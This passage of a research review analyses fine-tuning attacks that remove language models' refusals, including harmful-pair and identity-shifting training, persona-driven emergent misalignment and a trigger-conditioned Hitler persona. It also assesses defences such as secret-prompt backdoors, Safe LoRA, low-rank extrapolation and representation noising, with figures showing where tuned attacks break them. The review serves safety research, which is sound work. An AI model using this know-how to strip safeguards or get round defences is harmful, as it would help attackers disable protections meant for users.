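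Before attacking Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same researchers made its refusals deeper by training it on examples that start as harmful answers and then turn into refusals. Beginning the model's answer with 40 harmful tokens then produced harmful answers only 4.5 per cent of the time, down from 57.0. But the pure-bad attack succeeded on 55.2 per cent of requests and identity-shifting on 53.9. Shallow refusals can't be the whole explanation for these attacks, because the attacks also removed many of the deeper refusals.

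### A change of character

The persona account comes mainly from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this did not happen after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The educational version had the same answers as the harmful one, and only the requests differed. On the persona account, the model picks up the kind of character the answers imply, which is malicious when someone slips flaws into a program without warning but not when they write them for a class.

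In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into a large set of features, each with its own direction. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice and compared the average activity of 2.1 million features on 44 test prompts before and after training. They took 1,000 candidates from the features whose activity had risen, then kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

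The most effective direction was the "toxic persona" direction. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour. Some reasoning models trained to give bad advice also mentioned an alternative character in their written reasoning, in a few cases one from a well-known role-play jailbreak. Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, are directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to character traits.

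It is less clear that any of this explains why models stop refusing. OpenAI's team repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that the company had never trained to refuse, and bad advice made it just as misaligned, so emergent misalignment isn't simply the result of losing refusals. Complying with every request also doesn't seem to make a model malicious. Before the bad advice, this version had learned to answer every request, but only 7 per cent of its answers counted as misaligned, and those came from a few narrow areas. The identity-shifting persona is likewise obedient rather than malicious.

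*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) offers hints of a connection. The features selected for closer study include strengthened ones related to jailbreaks and uncensored personas, and weakened ones related to refusals. The researchers picked these by hand from written descriptions, so the selection is weak evidence of how much each kind matters.

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, measured changes in character and safety after training on harmless data, using standard questionnaires on dark personality traits and five prompt jailbreaks. With the ordinary training loss, agreement with the dark traits and jailbreak success both rose as training went on, but both could rise with more training without one causing the other. With inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for an unwanted behaviour to some of the training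 prompts, the dark traits still grew, while the paper reports little rise in jailbreaks. The evidence for this separation is shaky, since the average jailbreak rate after maths training was higher with inoculation prompting (10.1 per cent) than without it (8.5 per cent).

### Identity as a switch

A model may show a learned persona only under certain prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Every example had a system prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, the persona mostly did not appear without this system prompt. When testers included it, the model nearly always gave its name as Hitler.

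Other prompts worked too, including some that forbade unexpected characters. A prompt's resemblance to the training prompt seems to have mattered more than its content. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this reading with its finding that prompts that bring back more of a suppressed behaviour also produce hidden states closer to those of the training context.

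The training prompt brought back the Hitler identity almost completely but raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 6 to 13 per cent, so a model's description of itself is a poor guide to how it will act.

An identity string can also get into training data by accident. Some chat templates insert a default sentence naming the model and its maker if the developer supplies no system prompt. Every example then contains the same sentence, and the fine-tuned behavior could come to depend on it in the same way.

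Such a switch could also explain the identity-shifting results, because Qi and colleagues tested their attacked models with the persona prompt still in place. But harmfulness barely changed when Leong and colleagues removed the system prompts in their tests on Llama-2, so if a persona is responsible there, it has become the model's default character.

### Identity wording in safety training

Identity might also strengthen refusals. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Beyond Creed* on three models with four to eight billion parameters. Each training set had 130 examples, mostly refusals, and a teacher model wrote the answers in one of four styles. The first followed a plain list of rules, and the second turned those rules into the creed of an AI with a religious faith. The third kept the creed but replaced 20 ordinary examples with ones in which the model describes what it is. The fourth kept the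 creed's commitments but dropped all talk of faith and identity.

Before training, the models refused an average of 56.0 per cent of the 320 requests in HarmBench. Afterwards they refused 59.4 per cent with the rules, 62.7 per cent with the creed, 60.4 per cent with the extra identity examples and 75.1 per cent with the version that had no identity content, which had the highest overall refusal rate on every model.

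So identity language was not necessary for the largest gain, and more of it did not reliably help. Zhang claims no more than this, because the answers without identity content were also shorter and more direct. Their directness may have made the difference, perhaps by producing firmer opening words, but Zhang didn't measure the openings.

The models may also have become too ready to refuse. Zhang argues that they did not, because their scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady, but a model can answer such tests correctly and still refuse harmless requests. A result about adding refusals with a hundred or so examples also may not apply to removing them with ten.

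### Persona and opening against opening alone

Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *No, of course I can!*. They made two training sets of 5,000 examples from the same collection of everyday requests. One had a persona instruction and an agreeable opening that names the persona, while the other had only an agreeable opening, worded differently. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set, and on harmful pairs for comparison, then tested the models on 300 harmful requests. They also forced some answers to begin with a refusal and others to begin without one.

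| Training data | Model refuses | Harmful after a forced refusal | Harmful after a forced non-refusal | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.67% | 3.67% | 87% | 8.7% |
| Harmful pairs | 3.7% | 78% | 97.3% | 96% |
| Persona and opening | 17.3% | 5% | 87.3% | 73% |
| Opening only | 13% | 3% | 86.3% | 56% |

The overall rates suggest that the persona added 17 percentage points. But the other columns don't support this. The overall rate should be roughly

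p(refusal) × p(harm after refusal) + p(no refusal) × p(harm after no refusal)

This gives 73 per cent for the persona and opening together, as reported, but 75 per cent for the opening alone, far above the reported 56. Some of that gap might arise because a forced beginning differs from one the model chooses. Still, the model trained on the opening alone refused slightly less often than the one trained with the persona, so the persona's extra 17 points look doubtful. The same comparison on GPT-4o was uninformative, because neither dataset raised the rate above the 8.6 per cent measured before fine-tuning.

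Tests that forced how an answer began are better evidence. The identity-shifted model was no more likely than the original to produce harmful content once an answer had started without a refusal, and it nearly always stayed safe once an answer had started with one. Almost all the damage came from the model beginning with a refusal less often, as the opening-words account predicts. Having an aligned model write the first tokens of each answer also blocked several known attacks.

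A change in opening words explains the pure-bad model's behaviour less well. When the model was forced to begin with a refusal, it still went on to give a harmful answer 78 per cent of the time, so its training must have changed more than the opening.

This is the opposite of what Leong and colleagues found on Llama-2, where the identity-shifted model was generally the worse of the two at completing a refusal. The teams used different models and very different amounts of data. The content of the identity data may also matter, since half of the original ten examples only restate the persona, whereas all 5,000 of the later ones carry out a task. If restating the persona teaches the model something beyond the opening words, that effect would be stronger with the original dataset.

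Prompt jailbreaks offer some evidence that a persona can have an effect of its own. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) finds that role-play prompts add a persona direction to a model's hidden states, distinct from the refusal direction. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, strengthening the refusal direction cut the success rate of forced openings to 5.0 per cent but only roughly halved that of role-play. Suppressing the persona direction alone barely helped, leaving role-play success at 79.5 per cent, while doing both lowered it to 17.5 per cent. On Mistral-7B, doing both lowered role-play success only from 86.0 to 51.0 per cent. Training on a persona may work differently from prompting with one, but a defence that protects only refusals could miss part of the persona's effect.

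### What each account predicts

The two accounts lead to different expectations for each attack, and researchers have mostly tested those of the opening-words account.

| Prediction | Account | Attack | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the first tokens stops the attack | Opening words | Both | Held on two models, with a warm-up |
| The model completes a refusal once it has begun one | Opening words | Pure-bad | Failed on Llama-2 and Llama-3 |
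| The model completes a refusal once it has begun one | Opening words | Identity-shifting | Held on Llama-3, failed on Llama-2 |
| An agreeable opening works about as well without a persona | Opening words | Identity-shifting | One comparison, with inconsistent figures |
| The persona works without the fixed opening | Persona | Identity-shifting | No known test |
| A cautious persona with the same opening preserves refusals | Persona | Identity-shifting | No known test |
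| The model misbehaves even when the request is harmless | Persona | Pure-bad | Only indirect, from training on insecure code and bad advice |

The largest gap is that Kazdan and colleagues trained with the opening alone but not with the persona alone. Even if the 17-point difference were reliable, it would show only what the persona adds to an opening that already works.

The pure-bad attack is harder for both accounts to explain. Its data contains neither a stated persona nor a fixed opening, so the persona account works only if the model infers a character from the harmful answers themselves. The opening-words account explains why the first few updates do so much damage, but not why the attacked model so often abandons a refusal it has begun.

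## What trials of defences show about each attack

A defence changes one part of the training or of the model, so whether it stops an attack is evidence of what that attack depends on. For example, the constrained loss on early tokens nearly stopped both attacks when combined with a warm-up. Few other defences have been tested against both attacks under similar conditions, and most comparisons have important flaws.

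The available defences also depend on who runs the fine-tuning. A fine-tuning service can add training data, edit the weights afterwards and put its own text in front of every request. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip these steps, so the developer of an open model has to build any protection into the weights before release.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest defence is to add safety examples to the data the customer uploads. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, using refusals from a public collection. They added up to 100 safety examples to the set of 100 pure-bad pairs, and up to ten to the set of ten identity-shifting examples. The table gives the harmfulness rate, with the mean harmfulness score in brackets.

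| Safety examples per ten attack examples | Pure-bad | Identity-shifting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% (4.82) | 87.3% (4.67) |
| 1 | 72.1% (4.03) | – |
| 3 | – | 43.3% (3.00) |
| 5 | 26.4% (2.11) | 40.0% (3.06) |
| 10 | 23.0% (2.00) | 13.0% (1.58) |

Safety examples greatly weakened both attacks, but neither model became as safe as the original. In the bottom row, the answers that did not score 5 averaged about 1.1, so nearly all must have been plain refusals. The defended models refused most requests outright and fully complied with the rest.

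The results don't show which attack is easier to counter. The identity-shifted model was more harmful than the pure-bad model with five safety examples per ten attack examples, but less harmful with ten. Each figure comes from one training run, and the identity-shifting runs lasted ten epochs instead of five, so those runs used each safety example twice as many times.

The number of safety examples has to grow with the customer's dataset. Hsu and colleagues added ten to the roughly 50,000 examples in Alpaca, and the harmfulness score after training fell only from 2.25 to 2.04. Adding more safety examples to ordinary data also has limited effect. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

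Other teams have since used safety examples as a baseline defence against the pure-bad attack, including Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*. All the runs in the next table started from 100 harmful pairs.

| Work | Model and training | Safety examples added | Success rate without them | Success rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
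| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, service | 10 | 91.8% | 72.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, service | 11 | 75.64% | 60.00% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, full | 11 | 94.91% | 34.91% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, LoRA | 11 | 95.27% | 40.36% |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, LoRA | 10 | 95.76% | 1.21% |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LoRA | 10 | 94.85% | 3.64% |
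| *LoX* | The team's own aligned Llama-2-7B | 3 | 63% | 57% |

In the two LoRA rows for Llama-2, the remaining success rates were 40.36 and 1.21 per cent, even though both teams used the same model, harmful pairs and list of refusal phrases, and almost the same number of safety examples. The keyword rule does not explain the difference, because the model with the lower rate also had a mean harmfulness score close to the original's, at 1.064.

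The safety examples may explain part of the gap. Hsu and colleagues took theirs from a public collection, while Wang and colleagues picked one question for each category of harm and had Llama-2 write the refusals. Training settings may explain the rest. Whatever the cause, a success rate measured with one set of safety examples is weak evidence of how well the pure-bad attack would work against another set.

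### A secret prompt that brings refusals back

Wang and colleagues designed Backdoor Enhanced Alignment to help a service get more out of a few safety examples. The method adapts the backdoor technique for the provider's benefit.

The provider first generates a secret string of 150 random tokens and places it at the start of the system prompt in each of 11 safety examples. It leaves the customer's examples unchanged and trains on both sets together:

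minimise over θ:  Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ) + Σⱼ −log p(aⱼ | k‖sⱼ, uⱼ; θ)

The first sum runs over the customer's examples and the second over the safety examples. The secret string is *k*, and *k*‖*s* is that string followed by the system prompt. Whenever anyone later uses the model, the provider silently adds *k* before the system prompt. The string acts as a trigger that makes the model refuse, whereas the three trigger words in the 2023 backdoor experiment made the model comply.

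Wang and colleagues tested the method on both attacks. They used 100 rewritten everyday examples for identity-shifting instead of the original ten. The figures are attack success rates measured by the keyword rule.

| Model | Attack | Undefended | With the secret prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pure-bad | 94.91% | 3.64% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Identity-shifting | 89.45% | 0.36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Pure-bad | 75.64% | 14.91% |
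| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Identity-shifting | 48.72% | 4.7% |

Hsu and colleagues repeated the pure-bad test with LoRA and got similar results, with success rates of 7.58 per cent on Llama-2 and 10.91 per cent on Llama-3.

The defence worked better against identity-shifting on both models. Of the 275 test requests, the defended Llama-2 answered one after identity-shifting and ten after the pure-bad attack. A plausible reason is that pure-bad pairs train the model to comply with harmful requests while the safety examples train it to refuse them, with only the secret string to distinguish the two cases. In the identity-shifting mix, only the safety examples contain harmful requests, so no other examples directly contradict them. But identity-shifting was also the weaker attack without the defence, particularly on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

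Two controls on Llama-2 tested the effect of the string. In a model trained with ordinary safety examples, adding the string to prompts barely changed the pure-bad success rate (33.09 per cent with the string and 34.91 without), so random tokens do not cause refusals by themselves. In the defended model, leaving the string out raised the rate from 3.64 to 26.18 per cent. The same weights can therefore refuse or comply depending on a prefix. Pure-bad training doesn't have to destroy a model's ability to refuse, at least when the training data also includes safety examples that contain the string.

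The defence restored refusals but recovered little of the general ability lost in the attack. Llama-2's MT-Bench score was 7.16 before the attack, 6.02 after it and 6.25 with the defence. A fine-tuning service would care more about performance on the customer's own task. In a test that mixed the 100 harmful pairs with 1,000 dialogue summaries, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 72.00 to 10.55 per cent and hardly changed the quality of the summaries.

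The defence depends on the customer not knowing the string. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens partly because a customer who guessed a meaningful prompt could train against it. Meaningful prompts also worked slightly less well, with attack success rates of 7.27 and 7.64 per cent. They did not test the defence against a customer who had learned the string, and someone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave the string out.

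### Removing part of the update

Safe LoRA, the method that Hsu and colleagues proposed, needs no extra data. It edits the weight changes after fine-tuning, in three steps.

The provider first subtracts the weights of the unaligned base model from those of the aligned chat model, one matrix at a time:

V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

Hsu and colleagues treat this difference as a record of what alignment changed. The second step uses it to build a matrix that keeps the part of an update lying in the directions that alignment used. The standard formula for such a projection is

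Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

but it is slow to compute, so the team mostly used a shortcut that was about 250 times faster:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. In the third step, the provider compares each update ΔW with its edited version CΔW. If their similarity falls below a threshold, the provider replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it keeps ΔW.

On the pure-bad attack, Hsu and colleagues edited every matrix they had trained. The result on Llama-2 looks almost too good.

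| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success rate | Harmfulness score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.03% | 1.058 | 6.31 |
| After the pure-bad attack | 95.76% | 4.66 | 4.54 |
| After the attack and Safe LoRA | 3.03% | 1.055 | 6.34 |

The defended model matches the original on all three measures, so Safe LoRA probably stopped the pure-bad attack by undoing the fine-tuning. A true projection keeps some directions at full length and deletes the others, but the shortcut rescales every direction. For a square matrix, the average scaling factor equals the root-mean-square size of the entries in V. Weights in models like Llama-2 are typically a few hundredths in size, and the changes from alignment are presumably smaller. The shortcut should therefore remove nearly all of the harmful update, unless the update happens to lie along the few directions that alignment changed most.

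V is the difference between two trained matrices, so it probably has full rank. If it is also square, the exact formula makes Ĉ the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Yet Hsu and colleagues report a harmfulness score of 1.18 with this formula. Rounding errors in the matrix inverse could explain the score.

Their results on mixed data are more informative, because the model had also learned a useful task that the defence could have damaged. They trained Llama-2 on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful pairs, then edited only seven of the 64 updated matrices. The attack success rate fell from 45.45 to 8.79 per cent, while the summary score fell from 50.66 to 49.79. Much of the damage to refusals must have depended on changes to a few matrices that mattered little for summarising.

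The separation was less clean on other models. On Llama-3, editing about 35 per cent of the matrices only halved the attack's success rate, from 20.61 to 10.30 per cent. On Gemma, the rate fell from 93.33 to 32.42 per cent, but summary quality dropped by about 3.5 points. The rate was still lower than with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (50 per cent) or ordinary safety examples (90.61 per cent).

Hsu and colleagues did not test identity-shifting. Editing every matrix would presumably undo that attack too, but it would also remove whatever else the customer wanted from the training. The effect of selective editing is harder to predict, because nobody has checked whether the identity-shifting update is concentrated in a few matrices. The team also warns that attackers who know the method may be able to design attacks that evade it.

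### Strengthening alignment before release

Low-rank extrapolation, the method in *LoX*, starts from the same difference between aligned and unaligned weights but acts before the attacker gets the model. It exaggerates the most important part of what alignment changed:

W(new) = W(base) + ΔW + α·UₖUₖᵀΔW

ΔW is the change that alignment made, and the columns of Uₖ are the *k* directions that account for most of it. The researchers find these with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple parts ordered by size. They set *k* to the smallest number of directions that could restore the aligned model's refusals by themselves, which was six for their main Llama-2 model. With α at 1.25, the method multiplies the change along those directions by 2.25.

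The team then ran both attacks on the strengthened model and compared the results with those from mixing in safety examples.

| Defence | Pure-bad, 100 pairs | Identity-shifting, 10 examples (mean of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 84.3% |
| Low-rank extrapolation | 9% | 42.3% |
| Safety examples | 57% | 14% |

The two attacks initially appear to have opposite weaknesses. Low-rank extrapolation nearly stopped the pure-bad attack but only halved identity-shifting, and safety examples did the reverse. If that pattern held up, it would be some of the best evidence that the attacks work differently.

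The part of the pattern that concerns safety examples has weaker support. The team added three safety examples to the 100 harmful pairs (3 per cent) but one to the ten identity-shifting examples (10 per cent). Training also lasted five epochs for pure-bad and ten for identity-shifting. Hsu and colleagues nearly eliminated the pure-bad attack on another version of Llama-2 by adding 10 per cent safety examples, so they can work against this attack.

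The result for low-rank extrapolation depends on chance and on the settings. The 42.3 per cent is the average of three runs that ended at 12, 38 and 77 per cent, compared with an average of 84.3 per cent without the defence. Other values of *k* and α gave very different averages for identity-shifting on the same model, as the next table shows.

| Directions strengthened (*k*) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
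|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.6% | 93.6% | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 77% | 54.6% | 7.3% | 37.6% |
| 500 | 69.3% | 49.6% | 58% | 68.3% |
| All | 51% | 85.7% | 84.7% | – |

With 100 directions and α at 1, the defence was about as effective against identity-shifting as the main version was against pure-bad. With six directions and α at 0.5, the attack worked better than on the undefended model, with all three runs at 97 or 98 per cent. A developer could not have known in advance which setting to choose. The table suggests that protection against identity-shifting is erratic, but it does not support the idea that the attack resists this kind of defence in general.

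Results on other models are just as mixed. On a version of Llama-2 that the team had aligned with about a third as much data, identity-shifting succeeded on 69.3 per cent of requests without the defence and 81.3 per cent with it. Results from individual runs overlap, so the increase may be due to chance, but the defence clearly did not help. On two versions of Mistral, the defence lowered the average success rate from 48.3 to 16 per cent and from 36.6 to 3.3 per cent, although the attack also failed in one undefended run.

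Strengthening alignment also lowered the main model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5 before any attack, and it shortened some refusals of harmful requests to a single word. Part of the drop in attack success rates may therefore reflect weaker answers.

### Removing what a harmful answer draws on

Most defences try to preserve refusals. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried instead to remove the information that a model uses to write harmful answers, so that an attacker who defeated the refusals would gain little. Their loss has three parts:

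L = L(harmless) + c₁·L(noise) − c₂·L(harmful)

The first part keeps the model good at harmless text. The second pushes its hidden states for harmful text towards random noise at every layer. The third makes harmful answers less probable. c₁ and c₂ weight the second and third parts.

The team attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, far more than the original pure-bad attack used, at three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. After the attacks, the undefended model averaged between 0.47 and 0.74, and the defended one between 0.08 and 0.13. The defended model lost about a point on most tests of general ability and learned new harmless tasks as well as the original model did.

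In the same experiment, the team trained another copy of the model on refusals of 10,000 harmful requests before attacking it. This gave no protection, and the model averaged 0.74 to 0.76 after the attack. Yet a few dozen safety examples can greatly weaken the pure-bad attack when they are mixed into the attacker's own training data. Part of the reason is that the attack easily overwrites refusals taught beforehand, whereas examples in the mix keep training the model to refuse throughout fine-tuning.

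The defence also depended on which layers it could change. It failed completely when the first ten or so layers were kept fixed, but keeping roughly the last third fixed made little difference. Earlier work on the same model found that information about harm starts moving towards the end of the input at about layer 10, so a defence confined to later layers may act too late to disrupt this movement.

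The defence protects against fewer attacks than the main results suggest. It held when Rosati and colleagues trained it on some categories of harm in BeaverTails and attacked with others, but they report that harmful pairs from a different dataset can break it, as can higher learning rates and more data. The original pure-bad pairs come from yet another dataset, so a low score on BeaverTails does not guarantee protection against them.

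The paper also reports a trial against the identity-shifting attack, which it says the defence "can mitigate", but the main text gives no figure. This attack would be a good test of whether the defence removes harmful information, because its data contains no harmful text and so cannot restore what was removed. If harmful answers returned after the attack, the defence must have left the information in place.

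### Defences under tuned attacks

According to a review cited in *TamperBench*, papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defences that outside teams had tested lasted only several hundred.

The benchmark covers nine attacks. Six resemble the pure-bad attack in that they train on openly harmful data. Two others use benign data, and one alters the model's internal representations. For each pairing of attack and model, the researchers tried 40 sets of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, by no more than 10 per cent. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are.

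All 21 models tested, including five with published defences, reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Of the five defended models, only the one using a method called TAR was noticeably harder to attack. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but its knowledge score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

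The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models, each with eight billion parameters. Four left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others ruined the Llama models' general knowledge and still left average scores of at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

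Some of these methods do work against a weaker attacker. When the researchers limited training to 64 steps, made only 2 per cent of the data harmful and tuned two of the defences to this attack, one of them, Booster, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full LoRA attack, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any model, with or without tuning. The earlier successes may therefore have been real but limited to the mild attacks the defences were designed for.

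The results are strong evidence that pure-bad training defeats current defences in open-weight models once the attacker can choose the settings. They don't show whether identity-shifting would do the same, because none of the nine attacks uses it. The tested defences also don't include low-rank extrapolation or representation noising.

### Who can enforce a defence, and against whom

The next table shows who must apply each defence and how hard anyone has tried to break it. An attacker counts as adapting if they change the attack in response to the defence, even if only by choosing better training settings.

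| Defence | Who applies it, and when | Tried on identity-shifting? | Tried against an attacker who adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | Service, during training | Yes | No |
| Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | Service, during training and at every request | Yes, with 100 rewritten examples | No |
| Safe LoRA | Service, after training | No | No |
| Low-rank extrapolation | Developer, before release | Yes, on four models | Only with harder training on ordinary data |
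| Representation noising | Developer, before release | Yes | Yes, and stronger attacks can break it |
| Seven defences in *TamperBench* | Developer, before release | No | Yes, and most failed |

The first three defences look effective largely because their tests assume an attacker who can only upload data. That assumption is reasonable for a service, since its customers cannot remove the safety examples or the secret string. But customers can change the data, and these tests used published datasets that were not designed to evade such defences. A success rate of 3 or 4 per cent therefore measures how well the defence handles a known attack, and a determined customer might succeed more often.

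For open weights, Qi and colleagues suggested that licences could require safety checks, or a particular training method, before anyone releases a fine-tuned version. That might help with careless users, who have no reason to avoid the checks. The team acknowledged that such terms are hard to monitor and enforce against attackers.

Many open developers publish the unaligned base model as well as the chat model, and no defence of the chat model can stop an attacker from starting with the base model instead. In *TamperBench*, attacked base versions of Llama 3 with three and eight billion parameters ended up almost as harmful as attacked chat versions.
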